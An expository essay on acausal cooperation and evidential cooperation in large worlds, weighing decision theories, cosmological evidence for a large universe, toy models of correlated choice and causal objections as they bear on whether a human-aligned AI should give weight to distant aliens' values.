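# Acausal cooperation as a reason for AI to give weight to the values of alien civilizations

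## Why an AI might count alien values, and the ideas the argument needs

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who can never communicate or otherwise affect one another. Each helps the others because its own choice is evidence of what they choose, or because they predict its choice and act on the prediction. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Some writers on AI think it is relevant to the far future because it might give a powerful AI that serves human values a reason to give weight to the values of alien civilizations too.

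Suppose such an AI controls a galaxy and has filled most of it with what humans value. Using the last one percent of the stars the same way would add little. The AI has also inferred, but cannot check, that a civilization eighty billion light years away probably values huge, intricate crystals and wants them to exist everywhere, not only at home. The AI could use those last stars to make crystals instead. No signal could ever pass between the two sides, so the aliens would never find out.

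An AI might give weight to alien values simply because humans have direct moral concern for aliens, meaning that they care about aliens or their values for their own sake. Many ethical theories hold that someone's suffering or frustration matters just as much however far away they are. An AI that acts on human values shares this concern to the extent that humans have it.

Ordinary bargaining is possible between civilizations that may one day meet as they spread through space. An AI that expects a meeting could cede some stars in return for peace or goods, and each side could watch what the other does and withhold its half of the deal. The AI can't bargain this way with the crystal-lovers, because the two can never meet or observe each other.

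Acausal cooperation would apply even to them, and it comes in two forms. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent promotes the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere promote its own. In acausal trade, each agent acts on a prediction of how the other's action depends on its own. Neither form requires the AI, or the humans it serves, to care about aliens.

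Both require that humans care about what happens in places they can never reach. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* states this requirement explicitly. It is an introduction to ECL, under its older name, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies how to reduce suffering over the long run. In return for human help, the aliens can promote human values only in their own region, for instance by sparing the animals there from pain. Humans gain from this only if they care about pain outside their own region; otherwise the aliens have nothing to offer them. Values that extend to what happens everywhere are called universe-wide values, and the crystal-lovers need them as much as the humans do.

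### What it means for an AI to be aligned with humans

A human-aligned AI acts on human values. These could be the values humans hold now, including their contradictions and whatever rests on mistakes of fact, or the values humans would hold after reflection, if they knew more, thought more clearly and had time to argue things out with one another. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed a target of the second kind, called coherent extrapolated volition. "Extrapolated" means that the AI projects human values forward from where people stand today, and "coherent" means that it acts where the projections of different people agree. A misaligned AI has values that differ greatly from those its makers, human or alien, intended.

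On either version, the makers can leave aliens out, so that the AI consults only human minds, present or extrapolated. The AI may still take account of what aliens want. A trustee who manages a fund for one child, and has no duty to anybody else, will still pay suppliers, settle lawsuits and keep promises to strangers, because the child does better that way. She is told whose interests to serve, but she has to work out which dealings with other people serve them.

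An AI's values likewise determine how good each outcome is, while decision theory determines how the AI should connect its acts with outcomes. Two AIs with exactly the same human values could treat the crystal-lovers differently because one considers only what its act would cause, while the other also considers what its act would indicate.

### Four ways to decide

Robert Nozick published the standard test case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe it this way in *Functional Decision Theory*. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99 percent of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already left, and the contents will not change.

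Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be judged only by what it causes. Taking box A cannot change what is in box B. If the million is there, an agent who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is not, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. She is $1,000 better off either way, so a follower of CDT takes both.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what she should expect to be true given that she does it. Given that she takes only box B, the chance that it is full is 99 percent, and her expected payoff is $990,000. Given that she takes both boxes, the chance is 1 percent, and her expected payoff is $11,000, including the sure $1,000, so a follower of EDT takes only box B.

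The other case is closer to the subject, since it has two agents in it. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological copy of herself. They sit in separate rooms, they cannot communicate, and both know that they reason in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
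| Agent defects | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

Someone who follows CDT defects, because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the copy does. Her copy reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000. Someone who follows EDT cooperates, because her cooperating is very strong evidence that the copy cooperates too.

How good must the evidence be? Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent does, and *q* the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of *p* × $1,000,000, and defecting has one of *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Cooperation comes out ahead when

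*p* − *q* > 0.001.

The difference *p* − *q* is the agent's acausal influence on the copy, which is how much her decision changes the probability she should assign to the copy's cooperating, without causing it to cooperate. For a perfect copy it is 1. With these payoffs, even a much weaker resemblance would be enough to favor cooperation, because the million at stake is a thousand times the cost of cooperating. The same inequality applies to Newcomb's problem if *p* and *q* are the probabilities that box B is full, and the influence is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. Under CDT, this kind of evidence doesn't affect the choice. The agent uses the same probability that the copy cooperates for both of her options, so the advantage of defecting stays at $1,000.

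Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, recommends the same choices as EDT in both cases, but for a different reason. It says the agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output of that procedure would have the best results. For Newcomb's problem, they compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, so will the other, because both compute the same sum. A statistical link alone is not enough. If a bodily defect caused both a love of smoking and cancer, smoking would be evidence of a higher cancer risk, but the defect would not be computing anyone's decision, so functional decision theory would give no reason to abstain.

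Updateless decision theory is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before she learned her own situation. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017), the paper that introduced ECL, explains it with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a reliable predictor will ask the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor will pay her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying looks like a pure loss. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. Oesterheld treats updatelessness as a feature that can be combined with different decision theories. It matters when strong agents deal with weak ones, because an AI that already knows it controls a galaxy is in something like the position of the agent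 who has seen the coin.

Philosophers dispute which of these theories is right.

### How large the world is

ECL needs a large world, meaning a universe or multiverse big enough to hold very many civilizations that can never affect one another. Light cones limit who can affect whom. An event's future light cone contains every place and time that something starting from the event could reach at the speed of light or slower. Its past light cone contains every place and time from which something could have reached the event.

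Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach most galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts the present radius of the region we can still affect at 16.5 billion light years, and that of the region we can observe at 46.4 billion. We can therefore affect fewer than 5 percent of the galaxies we can see. Places now more than 62.9 billion light years apart can never affect each other, even through a signal that set out at the Big Bang. The crystal-lovers are eighty billion light years away, beyond all these limits.

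Ord's exact figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion accelerates forever. Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, notes that there is a limit to what we will ever see only if the expansion keeps accelerating, and that there are hints in recent observations that dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, may vary over time. If the acceleration stopped but the expansion continued, a signal could keep reaching new galaxies forever, and ordinary contact would be possible across more of the universe than Ord calculated.

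There are three physical reasons to believe in a large world, any one of which would be enough for the argument. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" broadly enough to include a single universe that is infinite in space.

The simplest reason is that space extends beyond what we can see. The observable universe looks the same everywhere when averaged over regions more than about 100 million parsecs (330 million light years) in radius, and cosmologists generally expect the same pattern of galaxies to continue beyond it. How far it continues depends partly on the curvature of space. A closed space curves back on itself, like the surface of a sphere, and is finite. A flat or open space is infinite unless it is connected in an unusual way.

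Measurements so far indicate that space is close to flat. Results in *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) imply, at 95 percent confidence, that if space is closed, its radius of curvature is above 343 billion light years. If it also has the simplest closed shape, its total volume is at least about 1,900 times that of the observable universe. Newer data lean slightly towards an open space. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), from a survey that maps galaxies and distant gas, reports a preference of about two standard deviations, which its authors still regard as consistent with flatness. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) points out that data from the Planck satellite alone once suggested the opposite, a closed space, so it would be rash to rely much on the newer result. No measurement of finite precision could show that space is exactly flat, and nobody can check that the curvature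 stays the same beyond the horizon. It is fairly safe to believe that the universe is much larger than the part we see, but the claim that it is infinite is an extrapolation, though a respectable one. Whether a universe of 1,900 times the visible volume would hold enough civilizations depends on how common they are, which nobody knows.

Inflation, a hypothesized burst of extremely rapid expansion in the very early universe, would make the world larger still. It would also explain why space looks so flat and uniform. In many versions, the burst never ends everywhere at once and keeps producing separate "bubble" universes, perhaps with different physical constants. Physicists are less united on inflation than popular accounts suggest. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) polled 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. According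 to Gizmodo, 50.8 percent chose inflation as the best explanation of this flatness and uniformity. In an earlier poll at a conference in Copenhagen, 44 percent of the 85 physicists who answered chose it. Neither group was a random sample of physicists.

Support for the bubble universes themselves is probably lower. Only a combined 28.8 percent of the 1,675 respondents chose either a multiverse or intelligent design when asked what explains the values of the physical constants. This is an indirect measure, because someone can believe in a multiverse without thinking that it explains the constants. Still, it casts some doubt on the suggestion in CLR's introduction that most experts arguably favour an infinite multiverse.

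The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is the most contested of the three grounds. On this view, when a quantum process could turn out in several ways, all of them happen, each in its own branch of reality, and the branches cannot in practice contact each other afterwards. Some branches would contain near-copies of people and AIs here. Afshordi and colleagues found 11 percent support for many-worlds, against 35.7 percent for the traditional Copenhagen interpretation, and both "no opinion" and "other" were more common answers than many-worlds. Many-worlds requires that the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum state, represent something real. In a separate poll by the journal *Nature*, described in Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, 36 percent of respondents held that view, while 47 percent took the wavefunction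 to be only a useful tool.

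## Cooperation with distant civilizations through correlated decisions

ECL grew out of an argument about much smaller groups. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and colleagues and asked each of them to play a game much like the prisoner's dilemma, once only and without talking to one another. He thought they should cooperate, because if they were all rational and had the same information, whatever reasoning led one of them to cooperate would lead the others to cooperate too. He thought a rational player would work out her move the way a schoolchild works out 507 ÷ 13, rather than choosing it. He called this kind of reasoning superrationality. "Super" refers to the group that the reasoning takes in, as in "superorganism", not to exceptional intelligence.

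### The donation game

Oesterheld simplifies Hofstadter's game to make the arithmetic easy. Each of twenty players sends in one letter, C or D. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player cares only about her own payoff and learns what the others sent only after the game is over.

Whatever the others do, she gets $5 more by choosing D. Her payoff ranges from nothing, if she alone cooperates, to $43, if she alone defects. But if all twenty reason this way, each gets only $5, whereas each would get 19 × $2 = $38 if they all cooperated.

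How alike do the players have to be for C to make sense? Suppose that when a player sends C, this raises the probability she should assign to each other player's sending C by *d*. This is her acausal influence on that player, the *p* − *q* of the prisoner's dilemma. Sending C then raises the amount she can expect from the others by 19 × $2 × *d*, and it costs her $5. It pays when

38*d* > 5, or *d* > 5/38 ≈ 0.13.

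An influence of just over 13 percent is enough, far less than she would have over a perfect copy. With a thousand players, the threshold would drop to 5/1,998, or about 0.25 percent.

Hofstadter was disappointed when fourteen of his players defected and only six cooperated. With Oesterheld's payoffs, each defector would have earned $17 and each cooperator $10. Still, there is some laboratory evidence that people are influenced by the argument for cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), players defected 97 percent of the time when they knew the other side had defected, 84 percent when they knew it had cooperated, and only 63 percent when they didn't know. Someone motivated by kindness or worry about her reputation should cooperate most with a known cooperator, but these players cooperated most when they didn't know the other side's choice, which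 is also when their own choice could still be evidence about it. The usual explanation is that they were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that people have strong superrational intuitions in daily life. If he is right, the decisions of someone who takes superrationality seriously don't correlate strongly with the average person's.

The argument for cooperating fails once a player knows what the others are doing. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has read years of these cards and become almost perfect at predicting them. He tells the player at his counter that eighteen of her nineteen fellow players will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no evidence about theirs, so sending C would cost her $5. The same would be true if he told her that all nineteen would cooperate. If he tells every player what the rest will do, they all have reason to defect, and they all end up with less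 money than if he had said nothing. An updateless player would send C anyway, because that was the best policy before she heard the prediction.

### From twenty players to a large world

The most thorough treatment of superrationality that Oesterheld knew of when he wrote was in *Good and Real* (2006), by the computer scientist Gary Drescher. Drescher called the idea "subjunctive reciprocity" and used it to argue that even an egoist has reason to treat other people well. He also discussed the many-worlds interpretation, but he didn't connect it to superrationality, which he applied only to agents on Earth.

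Oesterheld thinks this kind of cooperation matters little among people on Earth. They mostly deal with one another more than once, so they can reward and punish. They usually know a good deal about each other before they choose, and there are too few of them for weak correlations to add up to much. By contrast, civilizations that can never interact cannot reward or punish one another and have no reports of what the others chose, and there may be an enormous number of them.

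His example starts with someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a world with little of it left. This person can use his resources to remove a bit more, which is worth 1 to him and to others with his aim, or to create a society of happy people who make art and do science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Far away, an art lover has already filled her world with most of what could interest her. Her world also contains wars, loneliness, blood sports and suffering wild animals, and she could relieve much of this while giving up little of her art.

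Both have to decide whether to serve strangers' values when doing so helps the strangers far more than it hurts the helper. If they think alike, his decision to help is evidence that she decides to help too. If her help is worth 100 times what he gives up by helping, and his help is worth as much to people like her, then he gains on average as long as his decision raises the probability that she helps by slightly more than 1 percentage point.

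The argument can be put in six premises:

1. Very many agents exist whom we can never affect.
2. Some of them reason about choices like this one in much the way we do.
3. Some of those agents hold values that differ from ours.
4. They care about what happens in our region, and we care about what happens in theirs.
5. Each side can sometimes do the other's values more good than it costs its own.
6. If a choice is evidence that other agents act in ways that benefit our values, that is a reason to make it.

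It follows that we have a reason to benefit the values of such agents when doing so requires little sacrifice. A human-aligned AI would reach the same conclusion by reasoning from human values. Causal decision theorists would reject the claim that the evidence an action provides is a reason to take it, and the argument does not apply to agents without universe-wide values.

The correlated agents can be a tiny minority. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of all agents don't correlate with us in this decision, and that we have a 1 percent influence on each of the remaining billion. If we cooperate, we should expect ten million more of them to cooperate than if we don't.

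Multiplying a small probability by a large number can look like Pascal's mugging, in which someone gives in to an absurd demand because the promised reward is so vast that even a minute chance of it seems enough. Oesterheld replies that the reward here is likely. If each ball in a box of a million independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. This works as long as the chances are independent, and some of them may not be. A person can doubt whether her choice is evidence about *any* stranger with different values. If it isn't, she has none of the billion influences, so someone who thinks this likely is gambling on having any influence at all.

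Oesterheld also says that it doesn't matter if many free riders benefit from our help. That is true when help reaches everyone without using extra resources, as in the donation game. But if cooperators must divide a fixed amount, free riders may get most of it, and the cooperators would do better to promote values that other cooperators hold.

### Help without reciprocity

Ordinary cooperation usually depends on each side seeing what the other did and responding to it. In ECL, neither side responds to the other. The suffering reducer's choice is evidence about the art lover's choice even if she never hears of it, so he has nothing to verify. If he could see what she had done before he chose, he would be in the same position as the player at the post office.

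An agent also doesn't have to receive help from the same agents it helps. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) illustrates this with three agents in a ring, all of whom know that they reason in very similar ways.

| Agent | Gets by doing nothing | Can give instead |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $4 to B |
| B | $1 | $5 to C |
| C | $2 | $7 to A |

Only C can help A, but A can't help C. However, A and C face the same choice between keeping and giving, so if A gives, C probably does too, and A ends up with $7 instead of $1. If all three give, they get $7, $4 and $5 respectively, compared with $1, $1 and $2 if all three keep.

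A gives by clapping her hands, B by whirring her antenna and C by stamping her wheel, so their physical actions have nothing in common. Chi and Aldred think that civilizations with entirely different options could still face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to cooperating with others who reason this way.

The ring also shows that agents facing that abstract choice can need very different amounts of influence for giving to be worthwhile. A needs an influence on C of more than 1/7, and B needs an influence on A of more than 1/4. C gives up $2 for a chance of $5, so she needs an influence on B of more than 2/5. If every influence were 0.3, C would keep her money. A can work this out, so she would have no reason to give, and then neither would B. Agents who get different results from this calculation are not really in the same situation, even if they are all choosing whether to "keep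 or give".

Oesterheld also considers players arranged in a line instead of a ring. Each player can keep $2 or give $5 to those further down, and nobody can benefit anyone further up. As long as the players don't know their places, each of them probably has someone above her who reasons as she does, and giving is worthwhile if her influence on that player's choice is more than 2/5. Once they know their places, the player at the top has nobody above her, so she has no reason to give. The next player foresees this and keeps her money too, and so on down the line. Updateless players would still give even after learning their places.

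The line resembles a universe in which civilizations differ greatly in power. Suppose an advanced civilization comes across a primitive one and could easily destroy it for its resources. If the advanced civilization doesn't know whether stronger ones exist, its sparing the primitive one is evidence that stronger ones would spare it in turn. A civilization that knew it was the strongest would have this reason to spare weaker ones only if it were updateless.

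An agent who only pretends to cooperate has evidence that her counterparts are pretending too, which gives her a reason not to cheat even when nobody is watching. Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis, who would like the rule to be that everyone cooperates except people called Dennis. He likes this rule because it suits him. Other players have the same kind of reason to exempt themselves, so if Dennis adopts his rule, it becomes more likely that a player called Dana exempts people called Dana.

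### Do we correlate only with near-copies?

The agents most like us are near-copies of us, and they probably want what we want. Their cooperation would not benefit us, because any resources they spent on strangers' values would otherwise have gone to ours. If our choices are evidence only about near-copies, premises 2 and 3 are never true of the same agent, and ECL gives us no reason to help anyone.

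Oesterheld answers that values and reasoning can vary independently, because a decision theory works with any goals. He imagines a donation game for twenty sadists who reason alike and who win hours of torturing someone instead of money. Each should cooperate for the same reason as players who want money, although the result is more torture. He also points out that Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but have very different values. These examples also count against the idea that good reasoning leads every agent to one correct morality, in which case distant agents who reason well would have no different values to give weight to. However, two humans with overlapping intellectual interests are a small sample for drawing conclusions about aliens.

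An agent's values and habits of thought may be correlated, even though they can vary independently, because the same process formed both, whether that was evolution, culture or training. For example, a species that evolved to care about strangers might also be more willing to take arguments about strangers seriously.

Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* considers two groups of people who want to improve the far future. One group focuses on bringing about good things and the other on preventing bad ones, especially suffering. The case for ECL is almost the same for both groups, so a person's response to it should be about as good evidence of how the other group responds as of how her own does. People in both groups have in fact thought about ECL in similar ways, which supports this inference.

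But he also gives an argument on the other side. A person has already seen how people in general respond to such arguments, so her own decision adds little to what she knows about them. It mostly adds information about agents who resemble her especially closely and are in especially similar situations, and sharing her values may be part of resembling her.

Finnveden doesn't think either argument settles the matter. Intuitively, he guesses that his decisions provide at least 10 percent as much evidence about the decisions of people with different values as about those of people who share his own. He thinks a correlation is less likely with misaligned AIs, whose minds probably differ more from ours.

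Chi and Aldred further distinguish an agent's total acausal influence from the part it can use. Suppose someone gives to charity out of kindness. Her gift may well be evidence that similar people elsewhere give too, and this counts toward her total influence, but she can't use it. If she gives *because* her giving would be evidence about others, she is acting on a reason that most kind people have never considered, so her decision is no longer evidence about theirs. She can use only her influence on agents who also take acausal influence into account. Oesterheld makes the same point with an example in which cooperating for superrational reasons achieves nothing because the nineteen other players make fun of superrationality whenever they can.

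This removes most agents from the calculation, but enough would remain in a large enough world. It may also weaken the near-copy objection a little, because it excludes even people who share our values if they have never thought about ECL. The agents who remain share a way of reasoning, whatever their values.

### A model with a million agents

Chi and Aldred use a toy model of a million agents to show how much depends on near-copies. Ten thousand of the agents, including the one deciding, share the same values. The other 990,000 want things she neither likes nor dislikes, such as paperclips. Each agent can either defect and produce $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate and produce $3 worth, divided evenly among all million agents. So 3 cents of every cooperator's $3 goes to her values.

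Her choice raises the probability that any given agent chooses the same way. The increase is 0.002 for agents who share her values and 0.001 for the others. Her values can then expect to gain:

| Where the gain comes from | If she defects | If she cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Her own action | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| 9,999 agents with her values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| 990,000 agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
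| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

She should cooperate, even though she influences like-minded agents twice as strongly as she influences others. Almost all her gains from cooperating come from those others, while defecting benefits her almost entirely through like-minded agents.

The result depends on how her influence on the others compares with her influence on like-minded agents. If the latter stays at 0.002, cooperating is no longer worthwhile once her influence on the others falls below about 0.0007, roughly a third as much. At the bottom of Finnveden's range, it would be 10 percent as much, or 0.0002. Cooperating would then earn her less than $7, while defecting would still earn her $21. For cooperation to be worthwhile at that level, a cooperator would have to produce nearly ten times as much as a defector, instead of three times.

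Gains of that size are possible. The suffering reducer could do a hundred times as much for others as for himself, and he would then cooperate even if the correlation were only 10 percent. So we can't tell whether the correlation is strong enough without knowing how much the two sides stand to gain.

The absolute size of the influences matters much less. If both were a thousand times weaker, defecting would beat cooperating, $1.02 to $0.06, because the dollar she is sure of would outweigh everything else. If the population were also a thousand times larger, the payoffs would return to the original $21 and $30.

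Like the ring, the model works poorly for agents in different positions. It treats her choice as evidence about every stranger, including those who would lose by doing the same. An agent whose values nobody else shares would get about a third of a cent by cooperating and $1 by defecting, so it should always defect, and her cooperation shouldn't count as evidence that it will cooperate. Chi and Aldred acknowledge this limitation.

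They also suspect that the agents we can influence most have the least to offer us. On the many-worlds interpretation, close copies of us in other branches would probably choose as we do, but those copies are already working for our values. A misaligned superintelligence could do far more for us, but our choices are hardly evidence about its choices. They describe the ratio between the two kinds of influence as highly contested and take no joint position on it. Chi thinks the ratio is high enough for ECL to be worthwhile.

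### Could cooperation backfire?

The correlations discussed so far are all positive. If a correlation were negative, our cooperating would make some other agent less likely to cooperate. Suppose someone believes that 0.1 percent of the agents who have thought about ECL cooperate, and then learns that one of them, picked at random, does. She would normally raise her estimate slightly. With negative correlations she would have to lower it, which Oesterheld finds implausible. A few agents may follow the same reasoning and then do the opposite, but he doubts that evolution produces many of them.

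There is also a mathematical limit. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A does the same as C, so three agents can't all be opposites. Oesterheld extends this to any number of agents, *n*. Score each agent 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. The variance of the total score can't be negative, and it follows that the average covariance between two agents, a measure of how far their scores move together, is at least

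−1 / (4(*n* − 1)).

The average covariance between two agents' decisions to cooperate can be as high as 1/4, however many agents there are. If all *n* agents are equally likely to cooperate, the average agent's influences on the others add up to at least −1. This means its cooperating lowers the expected number of other cooperators by at most one, and can raise it by as much as *n* − 1. This holds only on average, so an agent with some reason to think itself unusual can't rely on it.

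An agent can't deliberately make itself a contrarian, so that it defects when everyone else cooperates, because it would first have to find out what the others do, and it has no way to do so. Also, if it resembles them closely enough for its choices to be evidence about theirs, then its attempt to become a contrarian is evidence that they are attempting the same thing.

A more likely danger is that cooperation also helps agents whose values are opposed to ours. Someone might refuse to cooperate because she thinks more cooperation would make the universe worse by her values. But refusing for that reason is evidence only about what agents who would also lose from more cooperation will do. Her opponents gain from it, so they would keep cooperating. She would still suffer the harm they do, and she would lose any help she could have received.

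### If there are infinitely many agents

All these calculations assume a finite number of agents. If space is infinite, or if inflation always continues somewhere, there are probably infinitely many. Oesterheld excludes this case from his calculations and acknowledges that it causes severe complications.

Suppose that infinitely many copies of an agent face the same choice, and that each copy earns $1 for their shared values if they defect and $10 if they cooperate. Both totals are infinite, and in the standard arithmetic of infinite cardinal numbers they are equal, so cooperating gains nothing. Proportions also depend on the order of counting. Every second whole number is even in the usual order, but the same numbers can be listed so that an even number appears only once in every hundred places. Similarly, the claim that 1 percent of infinitely many agents share one's values has no fixed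 meaning unless something determines the order in which to count them.

Infinity is a problem for everybody, but it is harder for ECL to avoid. If the universe already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, feeding a hungry child changes neither total, yet hardly anyone concludes that feeding her is pointless. On the standard model of cosmology, we can causally affect only a finite region. Someone who considers only causal effects can therefore compare the world in which the child eats with the one in which she doesn't, and ignore everything outside that region because it is the same in both. An agent who follows ECL can't do this, because her choice is evidence about what happens in infinitely many places. The agent's values gain in places where strangers give resources to them and lose in places where her near-copies give resources away, so she needs a way to weigh infinitely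 many gains against infinitely many losses.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to compare options in an infinite universe. One is to add up the value inside a sphere and let the sphere grow. One option is better than another if it yields more value in every large enough sphere. If the agents of the toy model were scattered evenly through infinite space, cooperation would be better by this test, because it would yield roughly $10 more for every million agents. But the method depends on distance, and there is no obvious distance between two bubble universes or two branches of the wavefunction.

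Another approach gives every location a weight, with the weights adding up to a finite number. Locations that can be described briefly might get more weight than those that need a long description. The sums then behave normally, but a person counts for less if her location takes longer to describe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. Ten times an infinite hyperreal number is larger than the number itself, so $10 for each copy is better than $1 for each copy. However, the value of an infinite sum can still depend on the order of its terms.

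None of these proposals is fully satisfactory, and there are proofs that no ranking of infinite worlds can meet every condition that seems obviously right. But ECL does not need a complete ranking. It would be enough to have a sound reason to prefer a world with more of what one values in each large region over a world with less. A finite universe would avoid the problem, but Chi and Aldred disagree about how likely such a universe is to contain enough civilizations for weak correlations to add up.

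## Whether correlation without causation is a reason to act

The last premise of ECL is that evidence about other agents' choices can be a reason to act. Someone could believe that the universe is infinite and contains countless aliens who reason exactly as we do, but still reject this premise and conclude that helping the aliens would waste resources.

### The causal objection

Suppose the AI would gain 1 unit of human value by keeping its last stars for human purposes. The crystal-lovers could produce 100 units of human value in their own region, and the AI doesn't know whether they will.

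| | Crystal-lovers help | Crystal-lovers don't help |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes crystals | 100 | 0 |
| AI keeps its stars | 101 | 1 |

Nothing in the AI's region can change what the crystal-lovers have done or will do. In both columns, human values do better by 1 if the AI keeps its stars than if it makes crystals.

Imagine an observer who wants what is best for humans and can see both regions. If she saw the crystal-lovers helping, she would want the AI to keep its stars, since the help would come anyway. She would want the same if she saw them doing nothing. The AI can't ask her, but it knows she would advise it to keep its stars. To make crystals, it would have to ignore the advice of someone who shares its values and knows more than it does.

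David Lewis called this sort of choice "managing the news". Someone who avoids the doctor because a visit would be a sign of illness has less evidence that she is ill, but she is no healthier. On the causal view, the AI would make the same mistake by giving up stars for good news about a place it can't affect. A closer resemblance to the aliens would only make that news more convincing.

Evidentialists reply that people who reason their way end up richer. Those who cooperate with their copies leave with a million dollars, and those who defect leave with a thousand. Causal theorists such as James Joyce answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could also reward people for picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that this is how to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison is unfair, because Newcomb's predictor responds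 only to what an agent will decide, regardless of how the agent reaches that decision, so anyone can win by predictably taking one box.

The appeal to winnings is less persuasive for ECL than for Newcomb's problem. An experimenter could count the money of a hundred people who took one box, but nobody could ever check whether civilizations that cooperated with distant aliens did better than those that didn't.

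Philosophers are divided. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, in which about 30 percent favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent favored taking one. The rest gave neither answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor taking both. These figures are more than a decade old, but they suggest that neither position is a fringe view.

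Causal decision theory (CDT) has difficulties too. In a case called Death in Damascus, Death predicts perfectly where a woman will be tomorrow and will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000,000. She can't escape, so she should save her $1,000. But if she follows CDT, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice. When she expects to stay, she thinks Death will be in Damascus and wants to flee. When she expects to flee, she wants to stay.

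Joyce proposes that she settle at the odds that make the two cities equally attractive, 50.05 percent for staying and 49.95 percent for fleeing. Yudkowsky and Soares object that she then wastes $1,000 about half the time and, worse, acts as though she had at least an even chance of surviving when she has none. By her own reckoning, she would gain nothing by paying $1 for a truly random coin that Death couldn't predict, even though it would give her a real even chance.

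### Smoking, chewing gum and the tickle defense

The standard case against EDT is the smoking lesion, which Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980. In this case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. People with the lesion get the cancer 99 percent of the time, and people without it 1 percent of the time, whether or not they smoke. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

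Suppose 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of people who refrain have the lesion. Given that the agent smokes, her chance of cancer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 89.2 percent. Given that she refrains, it is 10.8 percent. By the evidential rule, smoking is worth $108,000 + $1,000 = $109,000, and refraining is worth $892,000. So EDT seems to imply that she should not smoke, although refraining would have no effect on her health.

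If the rule gives bad advice here, it may also give bad advice about aliens. The best-known reply is the philosopher Ellery Eells's tickle defense. The lesion acts on her choice through a desire to smoke, and she can notice this desire (the "tickle") before she chooses. Suppose 90 percent of people with the desire have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Once she knows she has the desire, her chance of cancer is 89.2 percent whatever she does.

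| | Before she considers her desire | Once she knows she has it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $109,000 | $109,000 |
| Refrain | $892,000 | $108,000 |

EDT now tells her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, concede that it can handle the case this way and recommend that philosophers abandon the example. They point out that if everyone in the example followed EDT and refrained, smoking wouldn't correlate with the lesion.

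A related answer concerns the reasons behind a choice. Oesterheld discusses a chewing gum version in which 90 percent of people who chew gum die young of throat abscesses, compared with 10 percent of people who don't. A second study finds that a gene causes both the abscesses and the chewing, and that gum protects people. Among carriers of the gene, 89 percent of chewers die, compared with 99 percent of non-chewers. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8 and 11 percent.

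The people in the study presumably chewed gum because they felt like it. If someone reads the study and uses a decision theory to decide whether to chew gum, her decision is only weak evidence about her genes. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no longer evidence of rain if you know that the sprinkler was on.

This defense could also undermine ECL. If an agent's knowledge of her own desires and beliefs can remove the correlation between her choice and her lesion, perhaps it can also remove the correlation between her choice and an alien's. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following a version of EDT with the tickle defense takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. ECL would give such an agent no reason to cooperate with aliens either.

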